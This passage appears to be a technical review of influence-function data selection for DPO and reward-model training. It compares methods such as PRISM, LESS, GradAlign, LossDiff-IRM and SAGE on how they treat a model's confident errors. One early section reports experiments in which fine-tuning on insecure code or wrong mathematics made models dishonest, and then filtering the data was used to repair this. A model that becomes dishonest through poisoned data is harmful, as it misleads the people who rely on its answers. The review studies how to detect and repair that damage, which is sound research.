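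Using 5 percent of a pool of about 270,000 examples, PRISM beat *LESS* in 16 of 20 comparisons across four models and five measures, with the largest gains on TyDiQA. It lost on MMLU, a test of factual knowledge, with Llama-2-7B (45.4 against 47.1) and Qwen3-8B (74.1 against 74.7), and both times it also scored below random selection. It lost on the reasoning benchmark BBH with Llama-2-7B (38.1 against 41.7) and Llama-2-13B (49.8 against 50.1). These comparisons do not isolate the effect of the weights, because PRISM also uses paired responses and *LESS* does not.

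A second set of experiments tested whether filtering the training data could repair a model's honesty. Lin and colleagues fine-tuned models on data containing 1 to 50 percent harmful examples, such as insecure code or wrong mathematics, and collected the questions on which the models had become less honest. They paired each model's answers from before and after the fine-tuning and used these pairs as the target set. They then removed the training examples with the highest scores and retrained. Over 20 settings, with one run each, the average dishonesty rate was 57.2 percent both without filtering and after filtering with *LESS*, and 53.1 percent after filtering with PRISM. Removing the weight w worsened the ranking of harmful examples in all eight settings where they tried it.

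In the repair experiments, the preferred response is probably the bad one, because the aim is to find the data that caused the dishonesty. Lin and colleagues describe the weight, w, as "the strength of the misaligned paired preference". If the damaged model computes the weights, they are largest where it most strongly prefers the dishonest answer, which is where it is confidently wrong. If the pairs are relabelled with the honest answer as the good one, w becomes 1 − w, the weight in the DPO formula. On this reading, the repair results support giving confident errors more weight, even though they look like evidence for favouring what the model already prefers.

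### A target set with two directions

Suppose a target set holds 100 pairs whose gradients ∇m all have length 1. The model gets 90 of them right with p = 0.95, and their gradients lie along a direction u. It gets the other 10 wrong with p = 0.05, and their gradients lie along an orthogonal direction v, the blind spot. DPO influence weights each pair by w = 1 − p, so the 90 easy pairs have a total weight of 90 × 0.05 = 4.5 and the 10 errors have 10 × 0.95 = 9.5. The errors make up a tenth of the target set but have about two thirds of the weight. With equal weights, the totals would be 90 for the easy pairs and 10 for the errors. With PRISM-style weights, which use p in place of w, they would be 85.5 and 0.5.

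When u and v are orthogonal, a candidate along v gets a positive score under all three schemes, though a tiny one under PRISM-style weights. The outcome changes when the directions conflict, for example when u·v = −0.6, so that training on a pair along v lowers the margins of pairs along u. The table's scores for this case have not been multiplied by the candidate's own weight or divided by the number of target pairs, and they can be compared only within a row.

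| Weight of a target pair | Total weight, u : v | Candidate along u | Candidate along v | Errors needed among 100 target pairs for v to score above zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO influence, 1 − p | 4.5 : 9.5 | −1.2 | +6.8 | 4 |
| Equal | 90 : 10 | +84.0 | −44.0 | 38 |
| PRISM style, p | 85.5 : 0.5 | +85.2 | −50.8 | 92 |

With PRISM-style weights, the developer would train on more of what the model already gets right and reject the pairs that could correct its mistakes. Equal weights lead to the same choice here, while DPO influence selects those pairs.

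DPO influence also fails if the ten errors are missing from the target set. The candidate along v then scores 4.5 × (−0.6) = −2.7 before its own weight is applied. Multiplying by that weight gives −2.6 for a candidate with p = 0.05, but only −0.1 for one that the model already orders correctly with p = 0.95, so among candidates along v, more confident errors rank lower.

Whether gradient matching addresses a blind spot depends on how many pairs in the target set cover it, how the method weights those pairs, whether their labels are correct, and how strongly their gradient directions conflict with those of the other target pairs. Developers control the weighting directly, but the other conditions depend on data they may not have examined.

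### Coverage of the target set

A random target set can easily miss a small region of the data. In *Influence Functions for Preference Dataset Pruning* (2025), Fein and Aranguiz-Dias scored pairs of short summaries against 100 target pairs drawn uniformly at random. If a blind spot makes up 1 percent of the data, a sample of this size has a 37 percent chance of containing none of it and only about a 2 percent chance of containing the four errors the example requires.

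Choosing a target set to cover a particular skill can have a large effect. *GradAlign* (Yang, Du and colleagues, 2026) applied gradient matching to reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and learns from whether its answers are correct. In one experiment, about 12 percent of the pool came from Countdown, an arithmetic game that the model initially played badly, and the target set consisted entirely of Countdown problems. At the start of training, 93 percent of the problems GradAlign selected were from Countdown. For a comparison method that selected problems the model solved about half the time, the share was 8 percent at first and under 2 percent after 50 steps, because the model solved so few Countdown problems. The final test accuracy was 34 percent with GradAlign, 15 percent with the comparison method and 10 percent with random selection.

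So a score based on uncertainty under-sampled a region where the model was failing, and a target set from that region reversed this. Ten target problems worked nearly as well as 100. But the developers had to know that they wanted to improve Countdown, and Yang and colleagues warn that a mismatched target set would steer selection towards the wrong problems. The experiment also measured failure, not confidence, so it is only indirect evidence about confident errors.

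GradAlign's target gradient can leave out the hardest problems even when the target set includes them. GradAlign makes 16 attempts at each target problem and compares each attempt's score with the average. If all 16 fail, their scores don't differ, so the problem adds nothing to the target gradient. This happens 85 percent of the time for a problem that the model solves on 1 percent of attempts. DPO can still learn from such a problem because a labelled pair supplies a better response, even if the model would almost never write it.

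Equal numbers of target examples do not ensure equal influence either. Dai, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Influence-based Instruction Tuning Data Selection for Balanced Learning of Diverse Capabilities*, gave *LESS* the same number of target examples for each of seven tasks. The influence scores for some tasks were still much larger than for others, and the selection leaned heavily towards MMLU. Even so, at budgets of 10 and 15 percent, the model trained on the selected data scored slightly lower on MMLU than one trained on randomly selected data, and two to three points lower on BBH.

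Dai and colleagues corrected this by putting the scores for every target example on a common scale, then repeatedly adding the candidate that most helps a target example the selection has so far neglected. At a budget of 10 percent, their method averaged 46.0 over the seven tasks, against 44.4 for *LESS* and 44.9 for random selection. For small budgets, Nayak and colleagues favour a simpler rule that cycles through the target examples and selects the most similar remaining candidate for each. In the two-direction example, this rule would select a tenth of the pairs for the ten errors, however strongly u and v conflict. Both corrections give up the extra weight on errors, but they stop a large group of target examples from cancelling out a small one.

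### Who labelled the target set

A few wrong labels can steer the selection just as a few model errors can, because they receive the same large weight. If the ten pairs along v are mislabelled and the model is right about them, they still hold two thirds of the weight under DPO influence, and the developer will select data that trains the model to repeat the labelling mistake. Zhang and colleagues call the validation gradient an "imperfect proxy" for what people really prefer, and they discard the pairs with the highest influence as well as those with the lowest.

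A small target set can be enough if it is carefully labelled. In *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions*, Min, Lee and colleagues (2025) reversed 4 to 7 percent of the labels in a set of 15,000 preference pairs to favour either longer or more flattering responses. They then trained reward models on the altered data and scored each pair by its influence on a target set chosen to counter the bias. The score ranked an altered pair above an unaltered one about 80 percent of the time for length and 71 percent for flattery. As few as 50 target pairs gave accurate detection, but the figure fell to 62 percent when the target set came from a different dataset.

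Min and colleagues also applied the method to the original labels of the Anthropic-HH dataset, with a target set that favoured concise answers. People who checked the 100 pairs with the most harmful scores judged 38 to be correctly labelled and 47 to be mislabelled, compared with 13 mislabelled in a random 100. A developer who deleted all 100 pairs with the most harmful scores would have lost the 38 correctly labelled ones, and in some of those the longer answer may have been better.

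Developers sometimes have another model label the pairs. *ProDS* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) collected responses from two models, had GPT-4 judge which was better, and used the DPO gradients of the resulting pairs to select instruction data. With Llama-2-7B, this beat *LESS* by 0.6 points on MMLU and 0.4 on TyDiQA. But GPT-4 may share the trained model's blind spots, in which case the target pair's weight is near 0 and the error has almost no effect on the selection. If only GPT-4 is wrong, the pair gets almost full weight and its gradient points the wrong way.

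One safeguard is to limit how much any single target example can contribute. *Influence Functions for Efficient Data Selection in Reasoning* (Humane, Cudrano and colleagues, 2025) keeps separate scores for target questions that the model answered correctly and incorrectly. It also ranks the candidates for each question and averages the ranks, so that a question with unusually large scores cannot dominate. This would reduce the damage from a mislabelled target pair, but it would equally reduce the influence of a lone, correctly labelled confident error, because the formula cannot distinguish the two.

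### When preferences conflict

Gradient directions can conflict even when every label is right. For example, training a model to use jargon when answering specialists' questions can make it worse at answering laypeople's.

Selecting by DPO influence allows some of this damage, because the loss on a pair with p = 0.95 rises only slowly when its margin shrinks. The errors lose weight as training corrects them. In the two-direction example, once the ten errors have improved from p = 0.05 to p = 0.73, their total weight is 2.7, and the 90 pairs along u exactly cancel it even if their probabilities have not changed. A developer who recomputes the scores would stop selecting pairs along v at that point, with the errors corrected but not by a wide margin. A developer who computes them only once would continue, doing increasing damage to the rest of the target set.

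Conflicts seem to be common in preference data. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Selection for LLM Alignment Using Fine-Grained Preferences*, examined UltraFeedback, a dataset with separate ratings for different aspects of a response, and found explicit conflicts between aspects in nearly 30 percent of the samples. They trained a small reward model for each aspect and kept the pairs whose labels had the strongest support from the other aspects' models. Training on 30 percent of the data chosen this way gave better results than training on all of it.

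They attribute the conflicts mainly to poor data, and where that is true, dropping the pairs is sensible. But their method doesn't use a trusted target set, so it can't distinguish a bad label from a mistake that the small reward models share. If those models all reward jargon, a correct label for the plain answer looks like a conflict, and the pair that could have corrected them is among the first dropped.

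## Experiments that score labelled pairs by influence

A confident error can rank near the top or near the bottom by influence, depending on the target set. The most direct evidence on which is more common comes from experiments by Zhang and colleagues, in which pairs tend to score low when the model disagrees with the label.

### Training on the top, middle and bottom thirds

A pilot study used 5,000 training pairs, 3,000 target pairs and 300 test pairs from UltraFeedback. It trained two small models, Qwen3-0.6B and Llama-3.2-1B, with DPO for five epochs (passes through the data). After each epoch, it scored every training pair by its influence on the target set, divided the pairs into thirds, and continued training a separate copy of the model on each third.

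Training on the bottom third raised the loss on the test pairs and pushed the average margin below zero. The top third lowered the test loss at first and then raised it, although the average margin kept growing. Only the middle third lowered the loss and raised the margin throughout.

The formula predicts the result for the bottom third because the target and test pairs come from the same dataset. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the training pairs in that third are probably noisy or ambiguous. But a correctly labelled pair can also score low if its gradient conflicts with those of most target pairs.

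The result for the top third is harder to explain, because for any single pair a larger margin means a lower loss. But the average margin and average loss can still rise together. Suppose ten test pairs all start with a margin of 1 and a loss of 0.31. If three rise to 9 and seven fall to −1, the average margin rises to 2 and the average loss to 0.92. Zhang and colleagues interpret their curves this way, arguing that a few pairs gain large margins while the margins of many others shrink. But the average margin would also be 2 if nine pairs rose to 3 and one fell to −7, and the average loss would then be 0.74. In that case the model would have improved on nine pairs and become confidently wrong about one. The two averages are therefore not enough to tell whether the model got worse on many pairs or made a few new confident errors.

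Zhang and colleagues responded with the truncated influence function, which keeps a pair only if its score lies between a lower and an upper threshold. They argue that because annotators are subjective, an extremely high score may only show that a pair fits the target set's quirks. This is plausible in general, but it applies less clearly to their data, because the labels in UltraFeedback come from GPT-4's ratings rather than from human annotators.

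They also derive that if some target labels are wrong, each observed score is a true score plus noise, and more noise makes the observed ranking less like the true one. This is correct, but it gives no reason to prefer pairs in the middle of the ranking. If the true scores and the noise are independent and normally distributed, a higher observed score still means a higher true score on average. A simpler explanation for the pilot result is that the top third's gradients point in similar directions, so training on those pairs moves the model quickly in one direction until it overshoots. If so, stopping earlier might have worked as well as dropping the pairs.

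Truncation around zero favours pairs the model has already learned well over its confident errors. A pair's influence is its weight, 1 − p, multiplied by the alignment of ∇m with the target direction. Zhang and colleagues count the well-learned pairs as high-quality data and point out that these pairs have weights near zero, so their scores fall in the middle band. If the band runs from −0.1 to 0.1, a confident success with p = 0.98 stays inside it for any alignment between −5 and 5, but a confident error with p = 0.02 stays inside only if its alignment is between about −0.1 and 0.1, a range 49 times narrower.

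### Two cheaper scores

Computing exact influence for the 5,000 pairs took about ten hours on one H100 processor with the Llama model. Zhang and colleagues therefore looked for scores that need no gradients, and chose two that together took five minutes to compute.

One of them, LossDiff, uses an auxiliary model trained on the target set. It is the pair's loss under the current model minus its loss under the auxiliary model. If the auxiliary model is one gradient step of size η away from the current one, then to first order

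LossDiff(z) ≈ η ⟨ ∇ℓ(z), ∇L ⟩

where ∇L is the gradient of the average loss on the target set. This is the influence score again, multiplied by a constant. In practice the auxiliary model trains for much longer than one step, so the approximation is loose, but LossDiff still had a correlation of 0.77 with exact influence on the Qwen model.

The other is the implicit reward margin, m, which needs no target set. Its correlation with influence was 0.67 on the Llama model early in training.

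Zhang and colleagues combine the two scores into a rule called LossDiff-IRM, which keeps a pair only if it falls in the middle range on both. After the first two epochs of the pilot, 70 to 78 percent of the pairs selected this way matched the selection by truncated influence, compared with 60 to 70 percent for either score alone. This agreement is less impressive if the middle ranges are wide, since two random sets that each held 60 percent of the pool would already match on about 60 percent of their pairs.

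### Why pairs the model gets wrong score low

The positive correlation between margin and influence is the finding most relevant to the worry about confident errors. Influence tends to be lower for pairs the model gets more wrong, even though the factor 1 − p, which grows as the margin falls, might suggest the opposite.

Zhang and colleagues explain it intuitively. Training on a pair widens that pair's margin, and training on the target set widens margins in general, so pairs with large margins tend to produce updates that suit the target set. A first-order argument makes this more precise. When DPO begins, every margin is zero. After a short run that moves the parameters by a small amount Δ, a pair's margin is roughly

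m(z) ≈ ⟨ ∇m(z), Δ ⟩

With plain gradient steps, Δ is a weighted sum of ∇m over the training pairs. If the target pairs come from the same source as the training pairs, their average gradient points in nearly the same direction as Δ. The margin is then itself a measure of alignment with the target set, up to a constant, and the influence score is roughly proportional to (1 − p)m:

| Margin m | Weight 1 − p | Approximate influence, (1 − p)m |
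|---|---|---|
| −4 | 0.98 | −3.93 |
| −2 | 0.88 | −1.76 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.27 | 0.27 |
| 2 | 0.12 | 0.24 |
| 4 | 0.02 | 0.07 |

The direction of a pair's gradient matters more than its size here. When the model gets a pair wrong, the gradient usually opposes most of what the model has learned, and therefore most of the target set, so the pair's large weight only lowers its score further.

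A confident error can score high only if the target set contains something the model has not yet learned from its training. Zhang and colleagues use a held-out part of the training dataset as their target set, which makes a high score for such an error less likely because the two sets share the same gaps and labelling mistakes.

The approximation may also explain why the correlation fades, dropping to 0.06 on the Llama model by the fifth epoch. In the table, influence rises until the margin reaches about 1.3, then falls, and repeated training pushes many margins past that point. Repetition also lets the model memorise individual pairs, which gives them positive margins even when their gradients oppose the target set.

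Even the early correlation of 0.67 means that the margin accounts for only about 45 percent of the variation in influence. The correlation also covers all the pairs, most of which probably have modest margins, so the pairs with very negative margins could behave differently, particularly if they come from several regions with different causes.

### What the selection rule drops

For the main experiments, Zhang and colleagues used 48,908 training pairs and 12,227 target pairs from UltraFeedback. They first trained the model briefly on all the training pairs, such as for one epoch, then scored the pairs, selected a subset and retrained. For the two largest models, they cut the top and bottom 10 percent on each score, which left 64 percent of the pairs.

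They measured how often a judge, the language model Qwen3-32B, preferred the trained model's answers to those of the model before preference training. These are the win rates, in percent, on 1,000 UltraFeedback test prompts:

| Pairs used for DPO | Share of pool | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 100% | 77.6 | 61.4 |
| Random selection | 64% | 74.8 | 61.5 |
| Middle band by margin | 80% | 76.9 | 61.7 |
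| Middle band by LossDiff | 80% | 82.4 | 64.7 |
| Middle band on both scores | 64% | 84.0 | 67.3 |
| Pairs that the combined rule dropped | 36% | 64.3 | 54.8 |

The combined rule also beat training on the full data for three smaller models and on three other sets of prompts. Adding the target pairs to the full training data lowered Llama's win rate from 77.6 to 75.2, so the extra labels in the target set do not by themselves explain the gain.

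Training on the dropped pairs worked much worse than training on the selected ones, and Zhang and colleagues conclude that the dropped pairs have little value for the current model. But there were only about half as many dropped pairs, so a random set of the same size would have been a fairer comparison. The model trained on the dropped pairs still beat the starting model on these prompts, so they had some value as a group.

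The group is also a mixture of four tails. The 10 percent of pairs with the highest margins are ones the model already gets right, so training on them would have changed it little. In the 10 percent with the lowest margins, the model contradicts the label most strongly, and either the label or the model may be wrong. A very low LossDiff means that training on the target set made the model agree less with the label, which is some evidence of a label error.

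The pairs with the highest LossDiff are the best candidates for confident errors with correct labels. A loss is never negative, so a pair's LossDiff cannot exceed its loss under the current model. A pair with a LossDiff of 2, for example, must have a p of 0.14 or less under the current model. High scores therefore belong to pairs that the current model gets wrong, or at least has yet to learn, and that the auxiliary model handles better. The rule drops these pairs along with the rest.

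If the current model gives a pair a p of 0.05 and the auxiliary model gives it 0.8, LossDiff is 2.8 and the pair probably falls in the top tail. If the auxiliary model instead gives it 0.01, LossDiff is −1.6 and the pair probably falls in the bottom tail. If both models give it 0.05, LossDiff is zero, but the pair may still be among the lowest margins. The combined rule thus under-samples confident errors by construction, in the sense that it removes the pairs with the lowest margins. Whether it under-samples a blind spot depends on how many of that region's pairs lie in these tails, and the thresholds alone do not determine that number.

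The results for the separate scores suggest that the lowest margins are not the main source of harm. Cutting both margin tails helped the smaller Pythia models but made almost no difference for Llama and Qwen. Most of the improvement in the larger models came from the LossDiff cut. Because that cut removes both tails, the gain could come entirely from dropping label errors at the bottom, with the loss of useful corrections at the top too small to notice. Training on everything except the bottom tail would test this.

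A rival method, from Huang, Wu and colleagues' *Larger or Smaller Reward Margins to Select Preferences for LLM Alignment?*, scores a pair by the gap between the model's current margin and a target margin from an explicit external reward. A confident error scores high if that reward strongly supports its label. In Zhang and colleagues' tests on UltraFeedback, the method beat training on the full data with both models, reaching 80.0 with Llama and 67.8 with Qwen. The Qwen score is slightly higher than that of their own rule. Keeping pairs with a large gap was therefore not harmful overall, at least when an external reward supported the label.

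None of these averages would reveal a neglected region. If the region covers 1 percent of the prompts and the win rate there falls from 80 to 30 percent, the overall rate drops by half a point. Llama's gain of 6.4 points would mask that drop. The judge could also miss it, since a judge that favors jargon as the model does will count jargon-filled answers as wins.

### Pruning a reward model's data

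Zhang and colleagues leave the Hessian, H, out of the influence formula. In *Influence Functions for Preference Dataset Pruning*, Fein and Aranguiz-Dias estimate its effect and compare the scores with and without it. They trained a reward model based on Llama-3.2-1B on about 8,500 pairs of short summaries, adjusting only 0.12 percent of the parameters to keep the calculation manageable. For each of the 100 target pairs, they used the conjugate gradient method, which approximates H⁻¹ times a vector in repeated steps without building H.

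They ranked the training pairs by average influence, removed the most harmful ones and retrained from the original checkpoint. Removing 10 percent improved test accuracy by 1.5 percent, which was not statistically significant on 1,000 test pairs. Removing 15 percent left accuracy about the same as with all the data. Removing the pairs that gradient alignment ranked as most harmful did about as well as removing pairs at random.

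Gradient alignment was better at finding the helpful pairs. Removing the best 30 percent by that score reduced accuracy to chance, while removing the best 30 percent by influence lowered it only to about 56 percent. The two scores agreed strongly on which pairs were worst but hardly at all on which were best. The agreement on the worst pairs seems inconsistent with the pruning results, because removing either of two nearly identical lists should have nearly the same effect. The apparent advantage of the full influence function at 10 percent may therefore be noise.

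Fein and Aranguiz-Dias speculate that helpful pairs teach the model about unfamiliar contexts, where the loss surface is nearly flat and the Hessian matters little, while harmful pairs contradict what the rest of the data has established, where the surface is steep. They argue that gradient alignment can detect this conflict but does not measure how surprising it is.

The Hessian should also matter for confident errors. In a reward model that is linear in its features, each training pair contributes to H with a weight of p(1 − p), as in D-optimal design. If the pairs' gradients have length 1, a direction covered by 1,000 toss-ups has a curvature of 250, and one covered by 1,000 confident pairs has a curvature of about 20. Multiplying by H⁻¹ gives the second direction about 13 times as much weight as the first. Leaving out the Hessian therefore makes both positive and negative scores less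 extreme where the model is confident.

The pruning experiment can't show whether this helps to correct such errors, because its target set was random and it measured only overall accuracy. Fein and Aranguiz-Dias also deleted the posts that the summaries described, to save computation. An annotator may have preferred a summary because it was faithful to the post, and a model trained without the post can't learn this, so some of its errors would remain however well the developer chose the data.

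### Target sets built to expose a bias

Min and colleagues found that the choice of target set strongly affects how well influence scores identify pairs with reversed labels. They reversed some training labels to favour longer or more flattering responses, then used influence to find the altered pairs. For length, their main target set contained only pairs in which the shorter response was better, and the score ranked an altered pair as more harmful than an unaltered one 80 percent of the time. With a target set in which the longer response was always better, it did so only 20 percent of the time.

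A developer using the second target set would have discarded correctly labelled pairs and kept mislabelled ones. This is the clearest experimental sign of how selection could entrench an error. If the target set shares the bias, the pairs that would correct it score as harmful.

Random mistakes in a target set are less dangerous. When Zhang and colleagues reversed 40 percent of their target labels at random, Llama's win rate on UltraFeedback fell from 84.0 to 79.0, still above the 77.6 from training on all the data. Random reversals partly cancel out, so when margins are small, reversing 40 percent shortens the average gradient to about a fifth of its length but leaves its direction roughly the same. The other half of Zhang and colleagues' rule, the margin, doesn't depend on the target labels. The reversals that Min and colleagues studied did not cancel out because they all favoured the same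 kind of response.

Min and colleagues also tested the simplest alternative, treating a pair as suspect when the model gives its label a low probability. This ranked an altered pair above an unaltered one 62 percent of the time for length and 59 percent for flattery, compared with 80 and 71 percent for influence. A low probability was therefore weak evidence of a wrong label, perhaps partly because the reward model had trained on the altered labels for four epochs and had learned some of them. A developer who deletes low-probability pairs as label errors will delete many correct ones.

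Influence makes this mistake less often, but in large datasets the mistake still affects many pairs. To catch 80 percent of the pairs altered for length, Min and colleagues had to flag about a third of the unaltered ones. In their set of 15,000 pairs, that means flagging about 790 altered pairs and 4,700 unaltered ones. Some of the unaltered pairs had wrong labels to begin with, but deleting everything flagged would still remove a great deal of good data, including the pairs that could correct the model where the bias agrees with the truth.

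They also reversed the labels of the pairs with the most harmful scores, instead of deleting those pairs, and retrained the reward model. With 9.8 percent of the labels reversed, accuracy rose from 49.9 to 64.1 percent on test pairs where the shorter response was better, but fell from 44.9 to 38.1 percent where the longer response was better. Weighted by the number of pairs of each kind, overall accuracy rose only from 47 to 49 percent, which is close to chance, so the reversals mainly made the model favour shorter responses more.

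The result for flattery was better. Reversing 6.3 percent of the labels raised overall accuracy from 64 to 70 percent, though on only 321 test pairs. Accuracy rose from 55.6 to 71.9 percent where the less flattering response was better, but fell from 74.0 to 68.0 percent where the more flattering one was. In both experiments, the developers corrected errors on the kinds of pairs their target set covered and made the model worse on the kinds it left out.

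A target set can also consist of test questions that a model starts getting right or wrong after training. *Influence Functions for Efficient Data Selection in Reasoning* uses such a set, though its training data are worked solutions to mathematics problems, not preference pairs. Humane and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B on a small dataset and collected the questions it newly got right and those it newly got wrong. They then removed the 10 percent of training examples that pushed the model hardest towards the newly wrong answers, and retrained it. The model scored 78.8 percent on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, compared with 78.4 percent when a random 10 percent was removed. Removing examples that both encouraged the wrong answers and contributed little to the right ones gave a score of 81.1 percent.

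With one training run per setting, the smaller difference means little. When Humane and colleagues used the pairs selected with Llama to train a Qwen model, they found no consistent advantage. Zhang and colleagues likewise found that their rule's selections were more similar between models of the same family than between models of different families. Confident errors are specific to each model, so a list of useful pairs from one model can miss another's mistakes.

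### Rescoring during training

Influence scores also go out of date as the model learns. GradAlign, Yang and colleagues' reinforcement learning method, therefore recomputes the target gradient and the candidates' scores every ten training steps, using fresh attempts at each problem. It selects the candidates with the highest cosine similarity to the target gradient, usually the top quarter. The scoring adds about 65 percent overhead to training.

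In the Countdown experiment, the game's share of the selected problems fell from 93 percent to 62 percent after 50 steps, still about five times its share of the pool. The fall is consistent with the model learning the game and having less to gain from further practice, but noise in the scores could also produce it.

In another experiment, Yang and colleagues replaced the rewards for half of the training problems with coin flips to test whether GradAlign could avoid bad feedback. GradAlign drew 18 percent of its initial selection from the corrupted half. The comparison method that prefers problems the model solves about half the time drew 82 percent from it, because coin-flip rewards make the corrupted problems appear to be solved at that rate. After 100 steps, average accuracy on the test competitions was 44 percent with GradAlign, 37 percent with random selection and 15 percent with the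 comparison method.

With the target gradient, GradAlign can distinguish useful uncertainty from noise. But coin-flip feedback is easy to detect because it pushes the model in no consistent direction, and even so, the corrupted share of the selection rose to 30 percent by step 100. A grader that always rewarded the same mistake would produce consistent gradients, which GradAlign could reject only if the target set opposed that mistake.

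The scores are noisy because each one depends on a limited number of attempts. When Yang and colleagues scored the same problems twice with 32 attempts each, the two sets of scores correlated at only 0.30, compared with 0.79 for 512 attempts. Most of their training runs used 16 attempts. They argue that a rough ranking is enough, and the accuracy results support this for the pool as a whole. A rough ranking is less likely to be enough for problems the model rarely solves, where one lucky attempt can determine the direction of the gradient.

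A candidate problem on which every attempt fails has no gradient, just like a target problem, so it ranks below every candidate with a positive score. GradAlign is therefore least able to select the problems that the model fails most consistently. Rescoring gives these problems more chances. If a problem that the model solves on 1 percent of attempts stays in the pool, it has an 80 percent chance of at least one success over ten rounds. LossDiff-IRM scores each pair only once, after the warm-up, so a pair it drops then does not return when the model changes.

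## Experiments on pairs the model gets wrong

Passing over the model's confident errors matters only if training on them would have helped. Once the labels are known, a developer can test this by training one copy of the model on the pairs it gets most wrong and another on a random selection. The closest experiments to this test seem to contradict each other, since some researchers get better models by seeking out hard pairs and others by discarding them. Part of the conflict arises because studies use "hard" to describe different pairs.

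### A method that seeks out confident errors

Wu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Preferences Are Created Equal*, designed a method, SAGE, that deliberately ranks confident errors first. Its score comes from Newton's method, which treats the loss around the current margin as a parabola. If the parabola has slope g and curvature h, moving to its lowest point reduces the loss by g²/2h. For the logistic loss, the slope has size 1 − p and the curvature is p(1 − p). Leaving out the factor of one half gives

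g²/h = (1 − p)² / [p(1 − p)] = (1 − p)/p

This ratio is 49 for a confident error at p = 0.02, 1 for a toss-up and 0.02 for a confident success at p = 0.98. As first published, SAGE computes the ratio for each response separately, using the response's implicit reward in place of the margin. It then adds the two values and divides the sum by the pair's length in tokens. A small constant in the denominator keeps the ratio bounded.

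Wu and colleagues divide by the curvature to filter out toss-ups, whose gradients they consider unstable. But (1 − p)² and (1 − p)/p both fall as p rises, so the division doesn't change the ranking of pairs that have equal length and a single p each. It can change the ranking when lengths differ. Without the division, a confident error at p = 0.02 scores about four times as high as a toss-up (p = 0.5) of the same length, so it ranks below the toss-up if it is more than about four times as long. With the division, it ranks below the toss-up only if it is more than 49 times as long.

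The parabola is also inaccurate where the score is highest. At p = 0.02, it predicts that the loss will fall by 24.5, although the loss is only 3.9. Wu and colleagues call the score a heuristic, so the support for it comes from their experiments.

They tested it on mathematics, where a developer can check a label by comparing final answers. They started with 3,000 existing pairs and removed repeated questions and pairs whose two responses reached the same answer, which left 1,659. They then had a small model attempt 5,000 more problems and used its wrong answers as rejected responses, which brought the total to 4,134 pairs. The training loss was noise-contrastive alignment, which is related to DPO but also acts on each response's own reward.

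Before SAGE selects from these pairs, another language model sorts them by how obvious the flaw in the rejected solution is. It found the flaw obvious in 3,018 of them. SAGE starts training with a pool that is 90 percent easy pairs of this kind and gradually adds harder ones. It rescores the current pool every 25 steps, keeping all of it at the start and only 40 percent by the end. In many of the confident errors SAGE selects, the model therefore probably favours a plainly wrong solution.

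The table shows average accuracy, in percent, over eight mathematics benchmarks. The random subset contained as many pairs as SAGE used.

| Qwen2.5 model | Before preference training | All pairs | Random subset | SAGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters | 35.5 | 36.0 | 35.4 | 37.5 |
| 3 billion | 45.1 | 46.0 | 43.9 | 47.7 |
| 7 billion | 55.1 | 56.6 | 54.0 | 59.0 |

For the largest model, SAGE leads training on all pairs by 2.4 points, but 1.8 of those points come from five extra problems solved on two small competition tests, with 30 and 40 problems. The evidence for the smallest model is firmer because Wu and colleagues repeated that experiment with five random seeds. The average rose from 36.1 with all pairs to 37.3 with SAGE, a difference that would rarely arise by chance (p ≈ 0.008 in a paired test).

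On the smallest model, a selector in the style of *LESS* averaged 36.6, against 37.5 for SAGE. The standard deviation between seeds is about 0.6, so a gap this size between two single runs could be chance.

The ablations, in which Wu and colleagues remove one part of the method at a time, do not show that confident errors are responsible for the gain. Without any selection by score, the smallest model's average over four benchmarks fell by 2.2 points. Removing only the gradient term lowered the average by 1.6 points. The score is then 1/h, which is about 51 at both p = 0.02 and p = 0.98, so confident successes rank as high as confident errors. The difference between 1.6 and 2.2 points is too small to show how much either kind of pair contributes. One row of the ablation may also be a reporting error, because in an early version of the paper the scores without the difficulty-based pools match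 those of the untrained model to the decimal on all four benchmarks.

To test the claim about stability, Wu and colleagues measured how sharply each pair's loss curves along its own gradient. They compared the pairs SAGE kept with the quarter of the pool that had the highest curvature, and counted a training step as a spike if its gradient was more than twice the recent median. High-curvature pairs coincided with a spike in 21 percent of the steps that used them, and the pairs SAGE kept did so in 5 percent. This is good evidence that curvature and spikes are correlated, but it does not show that toss-ups cause the spikes. Curvature along the gradient is roughly p(1 − p)‖∇m‖², so it can also be high because ∇m is large, which makes the gradient itself large at any given p.

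SAGE's rankings change considerably during training. The rank correlation between early and late checkpoints was below 0.5, so a list of confident errors drawn up at the start would soon be out of date. Rescoring every 25 steps gave the best final accuracy of the intervals tested, though the others were only slightly worse.

### Pairs that models learn late

Gao and colleagues advise nearly the opposite, that the hardest pairs should be dropped. They define a pair's difficulty by its learned step, the training step after which its margin stays above 0.4 (a p of about 0.6). They measured this on 300 held-out pairs in 40 runs, with four models and ten subsets of the data per model. The models learned the pairs in a similar order across runs.

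This is consistent with the drift Wu and colleagues found. Every run may learn the pairs in the same order, while the set of pairs the model gets wrong changes as it learns them.

Because tracking every training step takes a lot of compute, Gao and colleagues use held-out loss instead. They split the dataset in half, train a model on each half, measure its loss on the other half, and average the results over three random splits. Held-out loss correlated with the learned step at 0.92 to 0.93.

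A pair can have a high SAGE score just because the model has not yet trained on anything similar. A high held-out loss is more serious, because the model has trained on thousands of other pairs from the same dataset and still gets this one wrong. If training on other pairs would correct a confident error, the pair has a low held-out loss and counts as easy.

Gao and colleagues trained four models on UltraFeedback and on Argilla-dpo-mix-7k, a smaller dataset known for its quality. Leaving out the hardest pairs improved the results for every model on both datasets. Training on the easy pairs in random order worked about as well as training on them in order of difficulty, so most of the benefit came from leaving out the hardest pairs. Their method, Selective DPO, keeps the easier half of UltraFeedback. On AlpacaEval 2, a test of answers to general instructions, it raised the length-corrected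 win rate of a Mistral model from 15.1 to 27.1 percent and that of a Llama model from 18.2 to 24.9 percent. The uncorrected rates rose even more, and they acknowledge that the method favours longer answers.

They then looked for the cause of the harm. Reversing the labels of the hardest 40 percent of pairs did not remove it, and using a reward model to find and correct wrong labels in UltraFeedback raised the Mistral model's win rate only from 15.1 to 15.4 percent. Mixing random pairs into every batch, in case the model was forgetting the easy ones, made no difference, and changing the learning rate did not help either.

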